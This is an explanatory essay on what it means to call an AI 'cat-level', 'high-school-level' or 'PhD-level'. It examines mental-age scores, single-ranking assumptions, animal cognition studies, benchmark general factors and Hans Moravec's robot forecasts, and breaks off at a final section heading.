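# Comparing AI to animals, children and PhDs: what such milestones assume and how they have fared

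## What do people mean when they call an AI "cat-level", a "high schooler" or a "PhD"?

A level comparison is a claim that an AI system matches, exceeds or falls short of a kind of animal or a person of a given age or qualification. People make these comparisons in research talks, at product launches and in headlines, but rarely say which abilities they are comparing. Some people also use them to forecast what AI will do next.

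### Three families, three uses

The comparisons are of three kinds. The first is to animals. In a 2024 talk, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, complained that machines learn far less well than animals do, even animals that are not especially clever. Griffin's report of the talk, *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*, ended by remarking that a cat could outwit the AI of the day. The second kind uses ages or school years. In an August 2025 speech, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, likened talking to the company's older model GPT-3 to talking to a high school student. The third kind uses qualifications, as when Altman called the new GPT-5 a "Ph.D-level expert" in the same speech. Smith (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*, quotes both remarks, along with one that likened GPT-4 to a college student, which could count as either the second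 or the third kind.

These reference points have little in common. A cat moves around the physical world using its own body and senses. A high school student is partway through a general education, and a doctorate certifies years of research on one narrow subject. Comparisons that sound contradictory can therefore both be true. When LeCun spoke, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4, so his comparison put the same technology below a cat that Altman's put level with an undergraduate. LeCun was talking about learning how the world works, while Altman was talking about conversation.

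People also do different things with a comparison, even when the animal stays the same. Three invented sentences about cats show the difference.

Someone who says "This robot finds its way around a strange house as well as a cat does" is describing an existing system. Checking the claim requires the robot, some cats, a few unfamiliar houses and an agreed way of scoring, and the result applies only to that skill.

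The claim "Nobody will build a human-level machine without building a cat-level one first" treats cat-level AI as a necessary step toward human-level AI. Tests of today's robots can't settle this claim. It needs an argument that human abilities depend on the ones a cat has. A machine that had a human ability but lacked the cat ability it supposedly depends on would count heavily against the claim. LeCun has made a weaker claim, which leaves open whether the order could be different. According to the technology site OODA Loop, he thinks "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI is likely to arrive years before human-level AI.

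*"Machines reached mouse level ten years ago and cat level this year, so they will reach human level in ten more."* Here the speaker treats the levels as points on a trend and extends it. The forecast depends on both descriptions being right, but even then the speaker needs a reason to think that the gap from mouse to cat is about as large as the gap from cat to human, and that progress will continue at the same pace.

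People can easily take a series of descriptions as a forecast. Altman's remarks about the GPT models each described a model, but together they sound like a steady climb through the education system. A listener may well expect the climb to continue without having heard any argument that it will.

### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the recent comparisons of this kind are about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is basically a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers turn such a program into a useful product.

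Developers start with pre-training, in which they run a huge collection of text, and often images and audio, through a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Whenever the network predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths a little. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a memory, which turns it into an agent that can work through a task with little supervision.

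A model does not learn in the order a child does, which matters for level comparisons. During pre-training, it takes in nursery rhymes and doctoral theses in the same few months. People also often compare a student with a product rather than a single model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with web access and other software, so "as good as a college student" may be true of the product but not of a model alone.

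Researchers mostly measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let them compare AI systems with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard form as a curated selection of questions and answers. If people have answered the same questions, researchers can also compare the model with them, and in this literature "superhuman" often means only that the model was more accurate than the average person on those questions. The same paper points out that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as though it were the ability itself, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems is said to have mathematical reasoning.

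The inference from test scores to practical ability can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Some benchmarks are out of date, many cover a narrow set of tasks, and sometimes the test questions were in the model's training data.

Turning a benchmark score into a level means finding the group of people who typically get that score. Psychologists did this with children more than a century ago, and they learned a good deal about what goes wrong.

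### Mental age

In 1904 the French government appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on schoolchildren who could not keep up with ordinary lessons. The commission decided that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but it did not specify what the examiner should ask. Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, set out to design the examination. Their 1905 scale had thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty (Minton, 1998). One easy test was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and the hardest was to explain the difference between abstract words such as "boredom" and "weariness".

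Three years later they sorted the tests by age. A test went to the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. An examiner could then average out a child's successes and failures and express the result as a "mental level", so a six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a mental level of eight. American translators rendered this as "mental age", which Minton notes implied an ordered progression of development that Binet had not intended. A person's or machine's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same test score.

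Binet had hedged the idea from the start. The scale was meant to establish a child's present state, and Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, expressly declined to make any prognosis from it. He thought it ranked people, which was enough for placing them, but did not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. He also warned that a severely disabled fifteen-year-old making his first attempts at speech, like a child of three, "can not be completely likened" to that child. Some such pupils had a fine musical memory or mechanical skill. One girl had a far better memory than her examiners but, in Binet's judgment, little intelligence.

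A small experiment from the same years shows how badly a single test can misjudge a person's level. Binet and Simon showed people a dozen pairs of long lines and asked which line in each pair was longer (Binet and Simon, *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, English edition, 1916). Ten seven-year-olds made five errors on average, and ten eleven-year-olds made three and a half. Binet himself made three, no better than several of the eleven-year-olds. A teacher made five, which would give the teacher a mental age of seven on this task, but it would be absurd to judge the teacher's general ability by that result.

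Henry Goddard, the American psychologist who edited the translation, recalled that when he first read about grading intelligence by years, he thought it "too easy, too simple". He changed his mind after trying it on the children at his institution in New Jersey, because the results agreed with what the staff already knew of them. This is decent evidence that the scale sorted those children usefully, but it does not address Binet's point that two people at the same level may be quite different.

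Psychologists later divided mental age by actual age to get the original IQ. Modern IQ tests instead compare people with others of their own age. Mental age survives as the age-equivalent score, or the grade-equivalent score when the unit is a school year. The companies that sell the tests are now among the critics of these scores. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* advises against using them to diagnose children or place them in classes.

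Pearson's main complaint about age equivalents is that a year of age does not represent a fixed amount of vocabulary growth. Children pick up words more slowly as they get older, so a year corresponds to fewer points on a vocabulary test. On one widely used test, a rise from 50 to 55 points moves the age equivalent by 4 months, from 4 years 0 months to 4 years 4 months, while a rise from 165 to 170 moves it by 22 months, from 16 years 4 months to 18 years 2 months. Age equivalents are therefore not an interval scale, meaning a scale on which equal steps stand for equal differences, and Pearson warns against adding, subtracting or averaging them. Extending a trend through age equivalents has the same problem, since it relies on the distances between them.

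An age equivalent also leaves out how much people of the same age differ. Riverside Insights, in *WJ IV Age and Grade Equivalents vs. Standard Scores and Percentile Ranks*, explains that the calculation uses only each group's average score. An assessment textbook from BCcampus describes a child of exactly eight whose vocabulary score, despite an age equivalent of 6 years 10 months, is within the average range for eight-year-olds. The spread grows with age. By seventh or eighth grade, according to Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, the average range runs from about fifth grade to tenth. With a range that wide, "performs like an eighth grader" is an imprecise description even of a person.

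What a grade or age score means also depends on what the test contained. A teaching page from SUNY Cortland describes a sixth grader who gets a ninth-grade score on the sixth-grade version of a test. The pupil has answered sixth-grade questions very well but has not attempted any ninth-grade ones. Similarly, CEM explains in *What are the minimum and maximum age equivalent scores* that it is better to think of a young child with a reading age of sixteen as reading very well for his or her age than as reading like a typical sixteen-year-old.

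The gap is widest when the two people with the same score are an adult and a child. An adult who has just moved to a new country may know as many words of the language as a local seven-year-old. The adult can also drive, keep accounts and raise children. The vocabulary score is accurate, but the phrase "vocabulary of a seven-year-old" encourages listeners to assume the adult is like a child in other ways. Listeners can make the same mistake about a machine, and they have far less other knowledge to correct it.

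### Turing's child machine

Childhood also has a role in the history of AI that is unrelated to measurement. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to build a machine that could do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would have needed fifty years to fill the storage, even if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a quicker method.

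Turing suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a programmer could write something like it. Educating the machine might then take about as much work as educating a human child. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution, except that an intelligent person would judge the results.

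Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. It would be built so that whatever it did just before a punishment became less likely and whatever it did before a reward became more likely. Reinforcement learning in today's LLMs rests on the same principle. Turing thought each reward or punishment carried too little information for this to be the whole method, so he also wanted the teacher to give instructions in a language. He had experimented with such a machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

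Turing's plan for building a child machine does not depend on matching it to a level, such as a child's age, at each stage. The experimenter judges each version by how well it learns. Turing expected the machine's education to differ from a child's, since it would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that teaching can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. A machine could finish its education able to converse as well as an adult without ever having resembled a six-year-old.

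## What must be true of abilities for such a ranking to work?

Turing could judge each child machine by how well it learned, so he did not need a scale with ages or species on it. Someone who calls an AI "cat-level" without naming a skill does need one. That speaker usually takes a single ranking for granted, meaning one order of intelligence in which animals, children, adults and machines all have a place. Four assumptions are involved, from weakest to strongest:

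1. Any two minds are comparable, because one of them does at least as well as the other on every task.
2. Tasks have the same order of difficulty for every mind, so whoever passes a hard one also passes the easier ones.
3. The steps are evenly spaced, so one step up means the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.
4. Progress moves along the steps at a steady rate.

A claim about one named skill, such as finding the way around an unfamiliar house, needs none of these conditions. The claim that a robot is "at cat level" in general requires comparability. The claim that nobody will build a human-level machine without first building a cat-level one requires a common order of difficulty, because if the human tasks were easier for a machine, it could do them without first being able to do the cat's.

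A forecaster who puts a date on the next level also relies on the levels being evenly spaced and progress being steady. The forecast could still be right if neither were true, for instance if each step were twice as large as the last and progress doubled in speed to match. But a list of levels is no evidence of that, and mental ages are not evenly spaced.

### A cat, a six-year-old and a language model

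The results in this table are invented but ordinary. The LLM has no robot body.

| Task | Cat | Six-year-old | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a toy that someone put behind the sofa | pass | pass | fail |
| Jump onto a shelf at twice one's own height | pass | fail | fail |
| Put on a coat | fail | pass | fail |
| Retell a short story | fail | pass | pass |
| Translate a contract into French | fail | fail | pass |
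| *Total if all tasks count equally* | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| *Total if the two language tasks count triple* | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| *Total if the three physical tasks count triple* | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The cat and the LLM each pass two tasks, with none in common, so they tie if all the tasks count equally. The LLM comes first, ahead of the child, if the language tasks count triple, and last if the physical tasks do. The cat ranks above the LLM exactly when the toy and shelf tasks together carry more weight than the story and contract tasks. Further testing of the cat or the LLM can't settle which ranks higher, because the weights depend on how much the person doing the ranking values each task.

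Without weights, the table gives only a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unordered. One mind ranks above another if it passes every task the other passes and at least one more. An adult who passes every task except the jump therefore ranks above both the child and the LLM under any positive weights. The adult does not rank above the cat, because the cat passes the jump.

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described the condition a set of tasks must meet to avoid these conflicts. In a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder task also passes every easier one. High-jump bars are an example, since anyone who can clear 1.5 metres can clear 1.2. Knowing how many tasks a person passed is therefore enough to work out which ones.

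If every task is pass or fail, comparability and a common order of difficulty are equivalent. When tasks have graded scores, one can hold without the other. Suppose an LLM gets 90% on algebra and 80% on riddles, while a child gets 40% and 50%. The LLM is ahead on both, so the two are comparable, but algebra is the easier task for the LLM and the harder one for the child.

Real results rarely fit a Guttman scale perfectly, so Guttman measured the fit with a coefficient of reproducibility, which is 1 minus the share of results that must change to get a perfect scale. By convention, 0.90 is good enough. The table has fifteen results, and the best order of tasks is toy, story, coat, shelf, contract. Three results then have to change: the cat's jump, the LLM's failure to find the toy and the LLM's translation. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 3/15, or 0.80. This overstates the fit, because the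 coefficient could not have been lower than 0.67. At least two of the three results on each task are the same, so changing one result per task would always be enough.

Testing companies look for a similar fault in individual questions. A question has differential item functioning if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. An arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen cricket, even if their arithmetic is just as good. The company can detect this because the rest of the test shows which pupils are equally able. Comparing people with LLMs is harder because it requires some questions that work the same way for both, and such questions may not exist.

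### Animals without a ladder

The animal levels come from the scala naturae, the old idea that living things form one ladder from lower to higher, with humans at the top. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) recounts how, in 1969, Hodos and Campbell attacked psychologists' use of this idea.

One of their targets was the work of Bitterman, who had tested goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one kind of experiment, an animal learned which of two options brought a reward, and the experimenter then repeatedly switched which one was rewarded. Rats got quicker at adjusting. Goldfish at first seemed not to, but Bitterman later withdrew that conclusion. Bitterman classed the animals' performance on each problem as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones, which Bitterman interpreted as a stage in an ascent of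 the "phyletic scale".

Hodos and Campbell replied that there was no such scale. Evolution produced a branching tree, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. Rats did not descend from goldfish, so a sequence of living species can't show how intelligence evolved. Macphail agreed with them about this. Their argument doesn't rule out ranking species by ability, though, because a ranking need not reflect ancestry.

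Macphail also worked out what would make one species literally more advanced than another. If every lineage gained the same mental mechanisms in the same order, because each mechanism depended on the earlier ones, living species would be at different stages of one progression. This is basically a Guttman scale with mechanisms in place of tasks. Macphail also allowed a weaker claim, that it is reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems, though the two may have evolved along quite different paths. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, goes further and defends a modified scala naturae in which greater complexity marks evolutionary progress.

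Macphail himself argued that experiments had not shown any difference in intellect among vertebrates other than humans, and that psychologists should assume there was none until they found one. A fish may do badly on a test because of how it sees, how it moves or how much it wants the food. He thought humans are more intelligent because only they have a specialised ability to acquire language. If he was right, mouse-level, cat-level and monkey-level are the same level, and a forecaster can't draw a trend through them.

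The published responses to Macphail's hypothesis were generally negative, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021). *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) argues from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence. Tom Zentall's *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is more sympathetic, but points out that the hypothesis may be impossible to refute, because an experimenter can never be sure that a test suits both species equally well. The hypothesis is therefore a weak basis for any conclusion about animals. But the difficulty of finding a test that suits both subjects is real, and it is worse when one of them is an AI system without a body.

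The most direct test of a single ranking compared apes with toddlers. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its location changed, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

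On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time, compared with 33 to 36% for the two ape species. Some tasks were easier to guess than others, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing species. Among the physical tasks, the chimpanzees were better at combining quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward, while the children were better at tracking an object after someone moved it out of sight. Neither species therefore ranked above the other even on the physical tasks alone.

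The match between chimpanzees and children of two and a half also depends on the age chosen. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes a later study in which Wobber and colleagues tested children and young apes between two and four. The two groups did about equally well on physical tasks at two, but after that the children did better.

At least one young chimpanzee has outperformed university students on a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a test in which five numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, left no time to look around the screen. Nine students got worse as the exposure got shorter, but a young chimpanzee called Ayumu did not. Ayumu's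 mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

The chimpanzees had ten sessions of this test and the students had one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both people matched Ayumu's accuracy of roughly 79%. This shows that humans can do the task, but two people are too few to show which species learns it faster. Roberts and Quillinan also overstate the original result in *The Chimp Challenge*. They describe chimpanzees remembering nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, but Inoue and Matsuzawa used only five at that speed.

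Read and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in working memory, against about seven for an adult human, and compare the chimpanzee's capacity to that of a child of four or five. Part of their evidence is that a quarter of the chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, never learn to crack nuts, which requires putting a nut on one stone and hitting it with another. Their estimate also assumes that the same performance takes the same amount of memory in both species. That is close to assuming a common order of difficulty, so the estimate is poor evidence that such an order exists.

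On these results, a chimpanzee matches a child of two and a half on physical tasks, does much worse than that child on social tasks, and matches a child of four or five in working memory, so "chimpanzee-level" does not correspond to any one human age.

### A formula for every mind

Perhaps the trouble is that all of these tests are short and somewhat arbitrary. A large enough set of tasks might give every mind a score, and a single ranking with it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define such a score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and took the range as wide as they could. An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. The formula is

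Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent π can expect in the environment μ. The sum runs over all environments that a computer can simulate, as long as their rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in only one environment and chess is not an especially simple one. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the score is a theoretical definition and not a practical test.

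The formula can rank any two agents, which the table of the cat and the LLM could not, because it supplies the weights. Those weights depend on which computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter note that changing the computer adds no more than a fixed number of bits to any program's length. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold.

Suppose one agent can only find its way through mazes and another can only do sums. On one computer the shortest maze program takes 10 bits and the shortest sums program takes 12, so the first agent scores four times as high. A second computer has arithmetic built in, so its shortest sums program takes only 8 bits, while the maze program still takes 10. On that computer the second agent scores four times as high as the first, although neither agent has changed.

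Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that changing the reference computer can move an agent from the top score to one arbitrarily close to zero. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference computer. They described an environment in which AIXI's first action results in zero reward forever, while any other first action results in the maximum reward forever. Some other reference computer gives this environment nearly all the weight, so on that computer AIXI scores close to zero and any agent that starts differently scores close to one. By a similar argument, every agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference computer.

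Leike and Hutter call these reference computers unnatural, and a defender of the formula could reasonably exclude them, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. Sensible choices also have odd consequences. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones determine almost the whole score.

Dropping the weights and going back to a partial order does not help either. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Whenever two agents behave differently, there is an environment that leads them to the point where they first differ and then rewards only one of them. So anyone ranking minds has to leave some environments out or decide how much each one counts.

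### The general factor in AI benchmarks

AI models are much easier to rank against each other. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming and general knowledge too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people and proposed a single underlying factor, which he called general intelligence. Statisticians measure the strength of the pattern by the share of variation in scores that a single number per person, or per model, can account for. For people, that share is typically 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

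For LLMs the share is usually higher. Krakauer cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the models' size explained only a quarter of the differences in that factor, so the factor was not just a measure of size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure is 90%, from nineteen models on five benchmarks. This pattern also makes it reasonable to merge benchmarks into one scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index.

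*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds one general factor in models' benchmark scores, but also some patterns that the factor does not explain. For example, models that do well on a benchmark of everyday common sense tend to do slightly worse than the factor predicts on a benchmark of resisting popular falsehoods. The paper also mentions a 2023 study in which Burnell and colleagues needed three factors.

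The pattern may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from early 2023 to March 2024. From September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, the figure was 64%. But that figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer does not treat it as statistically established.

We should expect models' scores to rise together, producing a strong factor, whether or not the models have anything like general intelligence. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer models likewise tend to beat older ones at everything. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text and that developers optimise for benchmarks they already know.

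Even a factor that perfectly explained the differences between models would not show how they compare with people or animals. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90% on olympiad mathematics and 5, 10 and 15% on a puzzle game. One factor accounts for all the differences between them. An ordinary adult who gets 5% on the mathematics and 100% on the game would do worse than every model on the first and better than every model on the second. The factor was calculated only from differences between models, so it can't be used to decide which result should count. Comparing the models with an animal would raise the same problem and would also require a different test.

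### Easy for people, hard for machines

People and LLMs can be ranked in one order only if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for both. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested this on models up to GPT-4, whose error rates are now out of date. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder. But even the largest models still made some mistakes on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely trust them.

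More recently, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use LLMs in place of students to try out new exam questions. The LLMs' answers can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. This is fair evidence that humans and LLMs partly share an order of difficulty, at least on the kind of questions used in schools.

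Other researchers have asked LLMs to estimate how hard a question is for people. Li and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), compared the estimates of more than twenty models with results from real students. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* reports that, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the average was below 0.50, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models agreed with each other more than with the students. Telling them to answer as a weak student barely changed their accuracy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions.

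A model's wrong estimate of what students find hard is only indirect evidence about what the model itself finds hard, since a teacher can misjudge a class in the same way. More directly, The Decoder also reports that most models correctly answered the US medical licensing exam questions that candidates most often failed. But a model that answers nearly everything correctly could have any order of difficulty, including the human one, so exams that LLMs have almost mastered can't settle whether models and people find the same things hard. The informative cases are those in which a model fails something that people find easy.

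In many cases, AI systems have succeeded at tasks people find hard and failed at tasks people find easy. Researchers call this uneven profile jaggedness. Roboticists had long known a version of it as Moravec's paradox.

A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, where a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that, when the benchmark came out, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Yet by the end of 2025, leading models could already answer most of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and Krakauer's fitted curve for their scores levels off at 92%. Guessing the models' results on the games from how easy the games are for people, a habit called human projection, would have been badly wrong.

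Eight months later most of the gap was gone. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also from November. The difference of almost thirty points came from the software around the model, so even "the level of GPT-6.2 Astra" is ambiguous on this test.

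In March the models were worse than ordinary people at these games, but a critic would have been wrong to conclude that they needed many years to catch up. Even so, the later scores do not show that people and models find the same tasks hard in the same order. Most people could play the games without any training and could never answer the science questions, while the models learned to answer the science questions first.

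## How did the forecast of lizard-, mouse-, monkey- and human-level robots turn out?

In the 1990s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast four generations of robots, with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. Most such comparisons are too vague to check years later, but Moravec gave dates and said what each generation would do and how much computing power it would need. Unlike most people who talk about animal levels, he also had a unit for the distance between them. He used MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second, where one instruction is a small step such as adding two ten-digit numbers.

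### From a retina to a brain

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of pictures. The computer ran at about 1 MIPS and was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed and set out to estimate how much computing a brain does.

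The estimate starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned that the retina reports to the brain on about a million small regions of the image. In each region it looks for an edge or a movement about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. To do the retina's work, a computer therefore needs

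1,000,000 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS.

The 1998 paper scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should be equivalent to about 100 million MIPS. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec used weight instead. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000. That gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

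Scaling by the number of neurons gives a much lower estimate. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio implies 1 to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's figure would be too large, although Sandberg concluded that it might be 10 to 100 times too small. Sandberg also made a second estimate, based on the number of signals between groups of neurons, and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He agreed that the retina is not a typical part of the brain, and said he would have used another part if he had known of programs that did the same job.

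Moravec's own estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain rose a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he began with 1 trillion operations a second, by comparing switching in brains with switching in circuits. In the 1980s he used the retina and neuron counts and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he used volume instead of neuron counts and got 100 trillion (100 million MIPS). In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a big enough computer in about ten years, but by the mid-1980s he expected one for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030.

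These errors matter less than they seem to, because computing power for a given price was doubling every year in the 1990s. At that rate, a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only seven years. A much bigger risk was that programmers would have enough computing power and still not know how to write the programs.

Moravec thought robots' abilities would grow with computing power because that had happened in computer vision. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and at 1,000 MIPS it could build a rough three-dimensional map. He blamed the slow progress of AI from 1960 to 1990 on computers that stayed at about 1 MIPS, as laboratories bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. The economist Robin Hanson, in the same commentary, objected that many AI researchers had avoided fields like vision because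 those fields needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought their programs lacked knowledge, which a faster computer does not supply. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he thought computing power normally determined how fast AI progressed.

Moravec also cited the chess computer Deep Blue as evidence. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Deep Blue had narrowly beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so the estimate fit if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been about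 as easy to believe, so Deep Blue is weak support for the estimate.

### Four generations of robots

The 1999 article gives dates only for the lizard-level robots (2010) and the human-level ones (2040). In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of Moravec's book *Robot*, Case (2000) reports that Moravec expected a new generation perhaps every ten years, which puts the mouse at about 2020 and the monkey at about 2030. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) raised the requirements and pushed the dates back.

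| Robot | Promised abilities | 1999 forecast | 2003 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Almost any simple chore, such as dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage, but only as programmed | 5,000 MIPS, 2010 | 10,000 MIPS, 2020 |
| Mouse | Learns from success and failure which way of doing a job works best | 100,000 MIPS, about 2020 | 300,000 MIPS, about 2033 |
| Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a mental simulation, learns by imitation, answers simple questions about its surroundings | 5 million MIPS, about 2030 | 10 million MIPS, about 2043 |
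| Human | Abstracts, generalises and reasons | 100 million MIPS, 2040 | 300 million MIPS, about 2053 |

The levels in the 1999 forecast are separated by factors of 20, 50 and 20 in computing power, which are fairly even steps. So Moravec, unlike someone who simply lists animals, had a reason to think the levels were roughly evenly spaced. But that spacing is only in computing power, and he had no comparable measure of ability.

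Moravec repeatedly postponed his forecast of lizard-level robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computers to make reptile-like robots possible within a decade. In 1999 he predicted them for 2010, and in 2003 for 2020. A shortage of computing power can't account for the last delay. Between 1999 and 2003 he doubled his estimate of the computing power they would need, which should have added one year if computing power doubled annually, but he moved the date back by ten.

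To show that robots were already on this path, Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, compares earlier machines to organisms. He likens a light-seeking robot from about 1950 to a bacterium. The Stanford Cart, which in 1980 took five hours to find its way through 30 metres of obstacles, is his slug, and his laboratory's mapping robots of 2000 are his guppies. These comparisons are about how well the machines moved around. A guppy also finds food, avoids predators and reproduces. The first robot could return to its hutch to recharge, but otherwise none of the robots could do any of these things.

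### What arrived, and when

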